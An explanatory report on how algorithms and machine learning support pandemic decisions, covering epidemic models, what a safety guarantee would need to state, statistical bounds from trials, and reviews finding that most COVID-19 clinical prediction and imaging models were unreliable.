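# Safety guarantees and the limits of automated decisions in pandemics

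## Which pandemic decisions do algorithms take part in?

People managing a pandemic have to act before they understand the disease. Health officials judge whether a cluster of deaths marks the start of an outbreak. Doctors choose who gets a scarce intensive-care bed, and governments choose whether schools stay open. Algorithms now contribute to all of these decisions. Some are equations or scoring rules that a person could work through on paper. Others come from machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in many past cases and applies them to new ones, often in ways that even its developers find hard to trace.

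How an agency uses a program's output matters as much as how the program produces it. A program provides decision support when a person weighs its output before deciding, whereas an automated decision takes effect without a person judging the individual case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) separates four steps: prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For example, a program may estimate a 30 per cent chance that a traveller carries a virus (prediction) and suggest a test (recommendation). A border officer then orders the test (decision), and a nurse takes the swab (execution). An agency can hand any of these steps to software, but each one it hands over leaves less room for a person to catch a mistake.

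### Four kinds of decision

*Leveraging artificial intelligence for pandemic preparedness and response* (Syrowatka, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2021) sorts 183 studies of machine learning, found in a May 2020 literature search, into six uses, including forecasting, outbreak detection, diagnosis and prognosis. Such uses fall into four kinds when grouped by the decision at stake instead of the task.

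| Decision | Who decides | Time available | Reach of one error | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging outbreak signals and forecasts | Epidemiologists and surveillance officers | Hours to days | From one wasted investigation to everyone who later catches the disease | A false alarm, yes; lost weeks, no |
| Treating patients | Doctors and nurses | Minutes to hours | One patient, or every similar patient if the fault lies in a shared tool | Often not |
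| Acting on individuals (tests, isolation, vaccines) | Public health officers | Hours to days | One household, or thousands if the fault lies in a rule | In part: officials can lift an isolation order but cannot recall an infection |
| Setting measures for whole populations | Ministers, governors, legislatures | Days to weeks | Everyone in the region | Governments can reopen schools but cannot return the lost months |

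Missing a real signal does more harm than raising a false alarm. A false alarm takes up a few days of an investigator's time, while a missed signal gives the disease time to spread, which later measures cannot undo.

Doctors in the clinic have far less time, but a doctor who misjudges a case harms one patient. A flaw in a prediction tool recurs in every hospital that has installed it, until someone compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. An error in a testing or isolation rule likewise recurs wherever the rule is applied.

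Decisions about population measures usually allow the most time for debate, and they involve trade-offs that infection counts do not capture. Syrowatka and colleagues note that stay-at-home orders may reduce illness and death from the virus, but that the accompanying economic decline, social isolation and delayed medical care also do harm. They add that many of these decisions were still based on expert recommendations rather than data-driven models.

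### From first signal to restrictions

In a hypothetical example, a new respiratory virus appears in a port city of ten million people. Overnight, software that scans news reports and local radio finds a story about a dozen unexplained pneumonia cases and places it near the top of a list. This ranking is the first use of a model's output. In the morning, a surveillance officer reads the list and makes the first human decision, to call the hospital. A laboratory then finds an unknown virus, and the health department declares an outbreak.

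Within a week the contact tracers have more names than they can visit. A program scores each contact's chance of infection, and the team leader sends her staff to the highest-scoring contacts first. In the hospitals another program estimates each patient's risk of needing a ventilator, and doctors consult it when they assign beds. By the third week modellers are estimating how many people carry the virus and calculating what would happen if the city closed its schools, banned large gatherings or did neither. The health minister takes the figures to the cabinet, which decides to close the schools.

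Software that ranks or filters alerts can influence which cases are investigated, even when a person formally makes every decision. *Exhausted Health Workers in DR Congo Struggle to Keep Up* (Bagalwa and Banchereau, 2026) reported that surveillance teams in Nizi, in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were receiving 60 to 70 alerts a day about possible Ebola cases in August 2026. One worker described working from 8 in the morning until 11 at night or midnight. Suppose such a team gets 65 alerts and can investigate 40. If the team leader works down a ranked list, the ranking determines which 25 wait, and the leader doesn't judge the cases at the bottom. A cut-off leaves even less to the leader. If the software hides every signal below a certain score, nobody decides whether to investigate the hidden ones, because nobody sees them.

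The cabinet faces a milder version of the same problem, because it has figures for the options the modellers calculated but none for others, such as paid sick leave. Haste makes these problems worse by encouraging automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should prompt doubt.

How much control people keep depends partly on their role. A person *in the loop* approves each decision, like an officer who signs every isolation order. A person *on the loop* monitors the system and can intervene, like a supervisor who can stop software that sends out test appointments automatically. A person *over the loop* sets aims and reviews overall results, like a health board that decides what share of tests should go to care homes and checks each month whether they went there. The supervisor and the board oversee automated decisions, while the officer uses decision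 support, provided that she has time to judge each case. If five officers work eight hours each and have to approve 3,000 isolation orders in a day, they have 48 seconds per order, and most of their signatures will probably follow the software's output.

### How modellers describe an epidemic

The figures that reached the cabinet would most likely come from a compartmental model, an epidemic model that moves people between groups. The simplest version has three groups (susceptible, infected and recovered) and goes by the initials SIR. Each day it makes two calculations:

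new infections = β × I × S/N

recoveries = γ × I

Here N is the population, S the number of people who can still catch the disease and I the number who have it now. β is the number of people one infected person would infect in a day if everyone were susceptible, and γ is the share of infected people who recover in a day. If β = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, 100 infected people in the city of ten million infect about 30 others in a day while 10 recover, so about 120 are infected the next day. If the number keeps growing by 20 per cent a day, about 23,700 people are infected after thirty days.

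The same two values give the reproduction number, the average number of further cases that one case causes. An infected person who passes the virus to 0.3 people a day for an average of ten days infects three. Kraemer, Tsui and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for modelling infectious disease epidemics*, distinguish the basic reproduction number R0, which applies when everyone is susceptible, from the effective number Rt, which applies to the population as it is now. The epidemic grows while Rt is above 1 and shrinks while it is below. If restrictions halve β, Rt falls from 3 to 1.5 and the epidemic keeps growing, but more slowly. A 70 per cent cut brings Rt to 0.9. Immunity lowers S/N instead of β, so Rt reaches 1 without any restriction once two thirds of the city is immune.

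Small errors in the inputs become large ones in the output. If the true β is 0.25 rather than 0.3, daily growth is 15 per cent, and after thirty days the city has about 6,600 infected people instead of 23,700.

Modellers have to estimate β and γ from case counts, which arrive late. Suppose 100 people fall ill every day, and the laboratory reports 50 of them on the same day, 30 the day after and 20 the day after that. On Wednesday evening the record shows 100 cases for Monday, 80 for Tuesday and 50 for Wednesday, so the graph falls even though the epidemic is flat. Kraemer and colleagues warn that such false declines can delay a response. The usual remedy is a nowcast, a statistical estimate of the current state of the epidemic. In this example it divides Wednesday's 50 by one half, the share of cases usually reported on the first day, and recovers the true 100. But if the laboratory falls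 behind and reports only 25 on the first day, the same correction gives 50, and the nowcast also shows a false decline.

Testing backlogs can also push estimates up. Early in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention cut their case projections substantially after laboratories tested a backlog of suspected cases, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO and Africa CDC launch joint Ebola response plan*.

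A scenario projection of that kind calculates what would follow if stated assumptions held, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen. In June 2026, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published Ebola scenarios that included a 65 per cent chance of more than 20,000 cases within three months, assuming isolation and treatment stayed poor and nothing else changed, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported. A lower count after isolation improved would not have refuted the projection.

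Forecasters usually attach a range to their numbers. A modeller might give an 80 per cent prediction interval of 300 to 600 hospital admissions for next week, meaning she expects intervals made this way to contain the true number four times in five. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Over 50 weekly forecasts, about 40 outcomes should fall inside. If only 25 do, coverage is 50 per cent, the intervals are too narrow, and a hospital that planned for the upper limit may have run out of beds more often than it had reason to expect.

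The matching idea for single probabilities is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and how often the events occur. If a tool is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted 20 per cent risk of death will die. Good calibration alone does not make a tool useful. A program that assigns every patient the hospital's average risk is well calibrated overall but does not help a doctor decide who needs a bed.

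Both properties can disappear under distribution shift, which is a change between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it is used on. For example, a screening tool might flag 90 per cent of infected travellers and 5 per cent of uninfected ones. If 100 travellers in 1,000 carry the virus, the tool flags 90 of them along with 45 healthy people, so two flags in three are correct. If only 10 in 1,000 carry it a month later, the unchanged tool flags 9 of them and about 50 healthy people, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are correct.

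A similar mismatch occurred at the start of the 2026 Ebola outbreak, but in laboratory tests rather than a learned model. The Bundibugyo virus caused the outbreak. It is a rare species whose genetic sequence differs by about 30 per cent from that of the species behind most outbreaks. According to WKYU's *This Ebola outbreak raises questions about when it all began* (2026), some of the first tests missed the virus because they were designed for the common species. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, and officials did not declare an outbreak until 15 May.

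### What is in use in 2026

The tools that health agencies say they use mostly help people judge signals and compile information. An official inventory at the CDC, the US federal public health agency, lists roughly 100 uses of AI. Almost a tenth of them were "agentic" in 2025, meaning that the software can carry out specific tasks autonomously. FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* describes one such use, a research tool that reviews literature, data and policy documents, which commonly takes a staff member three or four hours. The CDC advises health departments against using such software for tasks that call for professional judgement.

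WHO's regional office for Africa relies on a system that scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio for early signs of unusual illness. It is used in 44 of the region's 47 countries, according to Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence at the office (ICT&health, *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks*, 2026). In March 2026 the office added an early-warning platform, the Preparedness Data Exchange, which combines risk scores with laboratory trends, climate data and information on health staff. Officials can ask it questions in plain language and get answers with sources. Epidemiologists "remain central to interpretation", according to the launch statement, WHO Africa's *From data to decisions*, so the platform is designed to support decisions. In August, WHO launched a regional data hub whose functions include AI forecasting, according to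 Daba Finance's *WHO Launches Africa Health Data Hub For 47 Countries* (2026).

Koua credits epidemic intelligence with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. Yet three weeks passed before anyone declared the Bundibugyo outbreak. Software that scans the news can prompt an investigation sooner, but it cannot correct a laboratory test that misses the virus.

That outbreak had produced more than 11,000 reported cases and 5,400 deaths by mid-November, according to a joint statement in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026). Responders are using a wide range of tools against it. Koua lists a mobile-phone platform that stores and triages alerts from all sources, and tablets on which field workers record contacts and follow-up visits. In *How AI is helping fight the latest Ebola outbreak* (Akwagyiram, 2026), Richard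 Hatchett, head of the vaccine coalition CEPI, says epidemiologists also use AI to map cases against conflict areas, where armed groups may endanger contact tracers. CrisisReady (2026) published maps of population movement based on mobile-phone data to show where the virus might spread next.

Responders now use language models for paperwork. They digitised the notebooks of community health workers and used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to assess the reports, according to Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*, a Romanian retelling of a story in Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026). The account of the notebooks comes from Anthropic. Marie Roseline Belizaire, WHO Africa's regional emergency director, says that a situation report now takes an hour instead of a working day, though this figure does not measure accuracy.

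These tools can rank only people whom someone has listed. Bagalwa and Banchereau reported that in August between 60 and 70 per cent of new Ebola cases were among people whom health workers had not been monitoring as contacts. Ordering the contact list better would not have directly helped those people.

The forecasting tool LOVS shows how little evidence there can be for a deployed system. On 20 April 2026, a prototype predicted at least one new laboratory-confirmed spillover of a filovirus (the family that includes Ebola) in sub-Saharan Africa within six months. Apolitical's *LOVS* reports that the Bundibugyo outbreak was confirmed 24 days later and that the developers put the tool into operation in about a week. One correct prediction cannot establish that the tool is well calibrated, and the event was not very unlikely, because the DRC alone had seen 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks since 1976,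 about one every three years.

Researchers have proposed uses of AI in pandemics that go well beyond current practice. Kraemer and colleagues describe methods that could cut the running time of epidemic models from weeks to hours, and large pretrained models that might forecast a new outbreak from little data. But they note that AI has been demonstrated less often in infectious disease epidemiology than in the care of individual patients. The early COVID-19 literature also leaned toward patient care. Of the 183 machine-learning studies that Syrowatka and colleagues reviewed, 87 dealt with triage and diagnosis, and few of the tools were ready for practical use early in the pandemic. The review found 1,167 papers on traditional approaches, most often compartmental models. In one comparison of infection forecasts, a linear regression outperformed a neural network.

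The most ambitious proposals would use reinforcement learning, in which a system is trained by trial and error to choose actions that maximise a numerical reward. Such a system could in principle decide when a city closes and reopens. By contrast, the output of the tools reported from the Ebola response goes to people, who order the visit, the test or the closure themselves.

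## What would a safety guarantee have to say?

Making a system safer means reducing both the risk of severe harm and the uncertainty about how large that risk is. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) takes this definition from the engineering literature and applies it to programs that learn from data. Risk in this sense is the average severity of the possible outcomes, which an analyst can calculate if she knows how likely each one is. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle remedy, such as not knowing how a new virus affects pregnant women. Only outcomes above some threshold of severity count as harms. A triage tool causes harm in this sense if it sends home a patient with failing lungs, but not if it keeps a healthy patient waiting for an hour.

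Engineers have long guarded against uncertainty as well as risk. Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, list 24 principles that engineers use and argue that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps to explain them. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, describes a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, the chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and no calculation can correct for its own possible error. A hospital's equivalent might be a phone call the next day to every patient the software advised sending home. His argument doesn't settle how much to spend on such backups, which is a hard question when nurses are scarce.

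The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), written by a committee of American engineers and computer scientists, defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that setting. Engineers cannot calculate this threshold. The committee says they have to work it out with companies, regulators and the public.

### The parts of a guarantee

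A safety guarantee is a claim that a stated harm stays below a stated limit, under stated conditions and on stated evidence. Suppose a hospital uses a program to advise nurses on which adults with a respiratory infection can go home. Its guarantee might read:

> Fewer than 1 in 1,000 adults whom version 2.3 rates low-risk in this emergency department will die or need a ventilator within seven days. We are 95 per cent confident of this for the next six months, provided that the virus, treatments and testing rules stay as they were in our trial. In the trial, staff followed 3,000 low-risk patients for seven days, and none died or needed a ventilator.

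| Part | In the example | If the hospital leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Death or ventilation within seven days | "Safe" could mean anything from fewer deaths to shorter queues |
| System and use | Version 2.3, advising nurses on adults in one department | The hospital could install an untested update, use the tool on children or let it discharge patients automatically |
| Conditions | Same virus, treatments and testing rules | Nobody can tell when the claim has lapsed |
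| Probability and period | Fewer than 1 in 1,000, for six months | Almost any number of deaths fits the claim |
| Evidence | 3,000 patients followed, no deaths or ventilation | Nobody can tell a measured limit from a hope |

Even a complete guarantee can cover too little. A program that rated nobody low-risk would never break this guarantee, but it would fill the wards with people who could have gone home, leaving other patients without beds. The hospital therefore needs a second limit, on unnecessary admissions.

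The conditions are probably the easiest part to neglect, because they hold when the hospital writes the guarantee. Google's model for estimating flu from search queries was accurate at first, but by 2013 it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tentatively attributes the failure to changes in how people searched, some of which Google had caused by altering its product. Writing during the COVID-19 crisis, CSET added that policies change both the outcome a model predicts and the data it receives. For example, if a health department stops testing people with mild symptoms, then even with the same software, the patients who arrive with a positive test are on average sicker than those in the trial.

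### Proofs, bounds and measurements

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof about a model of the system and its surroundings. A developer could prove that the triage program never rates a patient low-risk if the recorded blood oxygen is below 92 per cent. The proof would cover every possible patient record, including kinds that didn't appear in any trial. But a badly fitted sensor could still record a false reading, and the proof doesn't show whether patients above 92 per cent will recover. Proofs about epidemic control likewise depend on an accurate model of the epidemic.

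It is harder to prove properties of a learned model than of a conventional component. An engineer can check a conventional component against a written specification, but the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, according to the National Academies committee. For example, an instruction to recognise patients who resemble the ones who died in these records is too vague to prove much about. Researchers have verified some properties of neural networks, but the committee says the methods need to scale better.

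A statistical guarantee bounds how often a method errs, provided the data meet a stated assumption. Usually the assumption is that new patients and test patients are drawn at random from the same population. Developers can obtain such a bound without understanding how the program works. Conformal prediction, which puts intervals around a model's forecasts that contain the true value at a chosen rate, is appealing for the same reason. But the assumptions do not hold in practice, according to the National Academies committee.

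Even a valid bound may describe only an average. If a tool misjudges 20 per cent of pregnant patients and nobody else, and 5 per cent of patients are pregnant, its overall error rate is only 1 per cent. In Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, says that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

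An empirical guarantee rests on performance measured in a trial, a validation study or everyday use. Measurement can pick up problems that a proof leaves out, such as slipping sensors and tired nurses, but only for the patients and period studied. The results also depend on how hard the investigators looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero harms to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. In the triage trial, staff who checked only their own hospital's records would miss a patient who went home and died elsewhere.

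The hospital's guarantee combines two of these types. The empirical part is that none of the 3,000 patients died or needed a ventilator. The statistical part infers a limit for future patients from that result, and the inference holds only if they resemble the trial patients.

In many industries, engineers assemble such pieces into a safety case, a structured argument that joins evidence to a claim. The hospital would put the 1-in-1,000 limit at the top and list the supporting claims beneath it, each with its evidence: the proof about oxygen readings, the trial, a study of how often nurses catch wrong ratings, and a test of whether managers would notice a rise in deaths. This layout makes it easy to spot a claim that has no evidence. But the National Academies committee points out that a safety case depends on a well-defined operating environment, and on the system running in conditions like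 those its designers considered.

The supporting claims can also fail together. The tool might miss 1 in 100 of the patients who are about to deteriorate, and a nurse judging alone might miss 1 in 10. If their errors are independent, both will miss only 1 in 1,000 of these patients. If the nurse follows the tool, both will miss 1 in 100. Hansson writes that engineers who arrange safety barriers in a chain aim, among other things, to make them independent, so that when one fails the next is still intact.

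### How many clean cases are enough?

If a tool makes harmful errors at a rate p, the chance that it makes none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded doctors of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or complications in their own series of operations. They give the rule for n above 30.

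For the triage tool, 3,000 cases with no harmful errors give a bound of 1 in 1,000, which still allows up to 1,000 harmful errors in a million decisions. The true number may be far lower, but the trial cannot show that. One death among the 3,000 would have raised the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the hospital would have needed about 4,700 patients in total, with no further deaths, to meet its limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, written for people who monitor drug safety, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups such as age bands, where smaller numbers give a higher bound. If 150 of the 3,000 patients were pregnant, the bound for pregnant patients is 1 in 50.

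In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, which the National Academies committee translates into one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. To support an equally low figure by trials alone, a developer would need 3 ÷ 0.00000011, or about 27 million, trials without a failure. A group of hospitals that triaged 1,000 patients a day would need 75 years to complete them. Engineers of safety-critical systems add redundant parts, restrict how operators may use the system and test the design strictly, rather than relying on a count of failure-free trials.

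Safety engineers commonly ask for an error rate of one in a billion from a system with an algorithmic component. The National Academies committee compares this target with an accuracy of 97 per cent, taken from a 2019 paper, on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition. Even a model with 99.99 per cent accuracy would err 100,000 times more often than that target allows. The committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and that engineers have to design systems that stay safe when the learned component is wrong.

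A risk of one in a billion would be an absurd standard for triage, since nobody expects it of a nurse. The tolerable risk depends partly on the alternative, which in a pandemic may be an overcrowded department with exhausted staff and no tool. A hospital could reasonably accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 if its nurses did worse without the tool, but it would have to measure how well they do without it.

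### Many patients, few pandemics

The 3/n rule counts independent trials, and a pandemic provides fewer of those than its number of patients suggests. Suppose a developer claims that the triage tool will work in the next pandemic because it worked in the last three. Each involved thousands of patients, but for this claim n is 3. The 3/n rule is inaccurate when n is this small. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the failure rate, so the record is consistent with a tool that fails in most pandemics. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out more generally that learning theory relies on averages over many cases, so a system that makes only a few predictions in use can do much more harm than its expected error suggests.

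Errors within one pandemic also come in clusters. If the 3,000 trial patients came from 30 hospitals, and a fault such as a wrongly configured link to the laboratory affects either all of a hospital's patients or none, the trial amounts to 30 independent observations. The bound is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

Shared software makes the clusters larger. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use their own tool, and each tool has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing dangerously when a new variant arrives. If the failures are independent, one hospital has a bad tool on average, and others can notice that its patients are faring worse. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same tool, the average is still one, but either every hospital is safe or every hospital fails at once. The expected harm is the same in both cases, which is a good reason to include uncertainty in the definition of safety. Sharing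 a tool also has advantages, because evidence accumulates faster and one correction fixes every copy.

A new disease also weakens a common safeguard, in which the program passes a case to a person instead of making a prediction. Developers usually set the program to do this when a patient falls near the boundary between two answers, such as "admit" and "send home". Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that distance from this boundary means little where the training data contain no similar patients, so a prediction can appear certain even when the disease is absent from the data. They recommend that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features. This requires a detector for unusual cases, and the National Academies committee warns that developers cannot check the assumptions behind such detectors before deployment.

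George Pappas, who chaired the committee, told the webinar that Frueh covered that safety engineers restrict the domain to reach a given level of safety, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises across all environments. This difference becomes acute when the hospital decides what its guarantee should cover. A guarantee restricted to the virus in the trial is credible but lapses when a new disease arrives. Extending it to every respiratory infection lets nurses use the tool from the first day of a new disease, but without any evidence that it works on that disease.

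### The comparison with medicines

One argument against demanding proof of safety from software is that regulators approve medicines and vaccines without it, relying on trials and later monitoring. The trials are often small. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed between European, Japanese and American regulators, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. Under the guideline, regulators expect about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, 100 of them for at least a year. If none of those 100 has a serious reaction, regulators accept "reasonable assurance" that the yearly rate is no higher than 3 per cent, which is the 3/n rule again. They do not expect trials to characterise harms rarer than 1 in 1,000.

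Vaccine trials can be much larger. In the main trial of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, researchers assigned 44,165 people equally to vaccine or placebo, according to the FDA, the US medicines regulator. For any harm that did not occur among the roughly 22,000 people in the vaccine group, the bound is about 1 in 7,300, or 136 per million.

Some harms are rarer than that. By June 2022, more than 17 million Americans had received the Janssen vaccine. Doctors had confirmed that 60 of them developed a syndrome that combines blood clots with low platelet counts, and nine of those 60 died. *Activation of coagulation and proinflammatory pathways in thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* gives the rate as 3.53 per million doses. A trial with 22,000 vaccinated people would have had about a 1 in 13 chance of including at least one case. For a 95 per cent chance, researchers would have had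 to vaccinate about 850,000 people.

Monitoring after authorisation found a risk of the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine that trials could not detect. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and CDC recommended pausing its use after reports of six cases of a rare brain clot with low platelets, as Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) recount in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. The pause lasted ten days. This is a strong argument against requiring proof of safety before using a triage tool, because the same requirement would have kept useful vaccines off the market.

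But the comparison supports trials and monitoring together, and many medical AI tools have had less of both. The National Academies committee observes that tools for medical imaging and diagnosis are now common, on the understanding that a human practitioner remains responsible for the patient. Safety engineers would usually want evidence before deployment that a system meets its requirements without human help. The committee recommends that manufacturers show that their systems are safe enough before broad use.

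Vaccines are also easier to monitor and to pause than triage tools. Clots with low platelets are unusual enough for six cases to stand out among millions of people. A patient who goes home on a tool's advice and dies of pneumonia looks like any other victim of the epidemic, so investigators need a comparison group to see the tool's effect. Regulators could pause the Janssen vaccine without stopping vaccination because two others were already in use. A hospital can switch off its triage tool only if its nurses can still triage patients without it.

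Vaccines and software differ less clearly in stability. A manufacturer can update software overnight, and an update may invalidate the trial, so most safety standards require fresh testing after changes. Yet an unchanged vaccine can also behave differently in different places. South African doctors reported only two cases of the clotting syndrome, both mild, among more than 9.5 million people who received the Janssen vaccine. That is about one seventeenth of the American rate at the same dose. An expert workshop summarised in *Understanding thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome after COVID-19 vaccination* called for research into possible genetic causes and for better surveillance in low- and middle-income countries. This argument relies on monitoring that neither a vaccine nor a triage tool has where surveillance is weak.

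One advantage of software is that hospitals can collect outcomes quickly and pool them. Suppose a new variant raises the triage tool's failure rate from 1 to 5 in 1,000. A hospital that sends home 40 low-risk patients a day would see a failure about every five days instead of every 25, and might need weeks to be sure the rate had changed. Fifty such hospitals together would see ten failures among one day's patients instead of two. But they have to wait seven days for those outcomes, and in that time they send home another 14,000 people. About 70 of them will die or need a ventilator, compared with 14 if the rate had stayed at the guaranteed limit.

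## How reliable were the clinical prediction tools of COVID-19?

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) assessed published COVID-19 models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a living systematic review, meaning one that is kept up to date with new research. By 7 April 2020, they had found 66 models: 47 for diagnosing the disease, 16 for predicting how patients would fare and three for finding people likely to need hospital care. Many developers reported near-perfect accuracy, but the reviewers advised against using any of the models.

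Most developers reported a C index, also called the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The 16 prognostic models had reported values between 0.85 and 0.99.

A high C index does not imply good calibration. A model that predicts half of each patient's true risk ranks patients in the same order as one that predicts the true risks, so it has the same C index. But a doctor who uses it to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 5 per cent will send home some people whose true risk is almost 10 per cent.

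### How the reviewers judged the models

Pairs of reviewers assessed the prediction models with PROBAST, a checklist that covers four areas. They asked whether the patients in the study resembled those the model was meant for, and whether doctors would have the predictors when using the model. They also checked how the developers had defined the outcome and analysed the data. A model with a high risk of bias may still be useful, but it will probably perform worse on new patients than its developers reported.

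Small samples were a common cause of unreliable predictions. One model for severe disease in children was built on data from 105 patients, of whom eight were severely ill. Its reported score was perfect, but was measured on the same 105 children. With so few severe cases, a model can fit the peculiarities of those children and fail on new patients, a problem called overfitting.

Other developers left out patients who were still in hospital when the study ended. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients, and when the study ends two weeks later, 20 have died, 30 have gone home and 50 are still on the wards. If the developers drop those 50, the death rate appears to be 40 per cent, but if ten of them later die, the true rate is 30 per cent.

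The last update by Wynants and colleagues covers studies published up to February 2021 and counts 731 new models or tests of existing ones. They concentrated on the 606 that dealt with prognosis, because wider access to virus tests had made diagnostic models less useful. They rated 545 of these at high risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 29 at low risk. Two thirds of the 606 used too small a sample, and only about a quarter came with a calibration plot, a graph that compares predicted risks with what happened.

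Many of the tools' flaws were avoidable. A quarter of the models had a low risk of bias in every area except the analysis, so their developers had collected adequate data but analysed them badly. Independent checks were also difficult for 262 of the 381 newly developed models, because their developers did not provide the underlying equation.

The reviewers singled out eight models that combined a low risk of bias with adequate performance.

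| Model | Intended for | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| QCovid (four models) | The general population of the UK | Hospital admission or death with COVID-19, separately for men and women |
| PRIEST | Emergency patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 | Death or organ support within 30 days |
| ISARIC 4C Deterioration | Hospital patients | Ventilatory support, critical care or death |
| Carr | Hospital patients | Intensive care or death |
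| Xie | Hospital patients | Death |

The reviewers wanted even these models tested further in other places before doctors relied on them. There was little evidence from independent testing, since all 22 external validations at low risk of bias came from one study of 411 patients at a British centre. The C index in those validations ranged from 0.56 to 0.78, compared with 0.77 to 0.93 in the sound development studies.

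Locquet, Diep and colleagues (2021) were less severe in *A systematic review of prediction models to diagnose COVID-19 in adults*. They applied the same checklist to 13 diagnostic models, rated the risk of bias as generally low and called all of the models effective to some degree. They had excluded preprints, which may have removed some of the weakest work. But they counted discrimination as good if the AUC was above 0.5, which only means better than chance, and three of the models were each developed with data from 100 patients. Another of the 13, based on routine blood tests, had much better support because its developers trained it on about 12,000 patients and tested it on more than 170,000 others.

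### What the imaging models learned

Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, examined in detail 61 studies of models that read chest X-rays and CT scans, and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. They had excluded another 258 studies, including some from leading journals, for inadequate documentation, so they may have missed a few better models.

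About half of the 61 studies used public image collections. Researchers often merged existing collections and released the result under a new name, which Roberts and colleagues call a "Frankenstein dataset". The compilers of one such dataset did not notice that one of its components already contained another. A developer who trains a model on one collection and tests it on a second may therefore be testing it partly on images it was trained on. If a model classifies 70 per cent of new images correctly but has memorised the answers for 30 per cent of the test images, its measured accuracy will be 79 per cent (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 70). In one of the 61 studies, the developers said they had tested their model on outside data, but that dataset already included their training data.

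The choice of patients without COVID-19 for comparison could also inflate the results. In 16 of the 61 studies, the comparison group came from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were adults. A model can do well on such data by distinguishing children from adults. In an emergency department, it might label every adult with ordinary pneumonia as a COVID-19 case.

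A model can also learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. To find out how much this mattered, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used the usual method to train a network on 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images without COVID-19 from one American hospital. Every difference between the sources therefore coincided with the diagnosis, even the style of the letters marking the patient's left and right sides. The network did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half its performance on images from Spain.

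To check the explanation, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a COVID-19 image and one without the disease. This moved the network's estimate towards the diagnosis associated with the new marker, and did so more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image also raised the estimated odds of COVID-19, because patients were positioned differently in the two sources.

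Testing a model on images from elsewhere is an obvious remedy, but in 47 of the 61 studies that Roberts and colleagues examined, developers used only data from the original source. DeGrave and colleagues add that outside testing can miss a shortcut that works in many hospitals. For example, radiographers usually X-ray immobile patients from front to back and other patients from back to front. A model that detects the direction could pass a test in another hospital by using this sign of how ill staff thought the patient was, without finding anything in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore want developers to examine which parts of an image a model uses as well as how often it is right.

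### Testing the models in other hospitals

*Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) is the largest comparison of mortality models. It used the individual records of 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries, admitted between November 2019 and April 2021, to calculate the risk that each of eight models would have given them, and compared that risk with the actual outcome. It did this separately in 27 groups of patients, mostly hospitals or countries, before combining the results, to measure how far performance varied from place to place.

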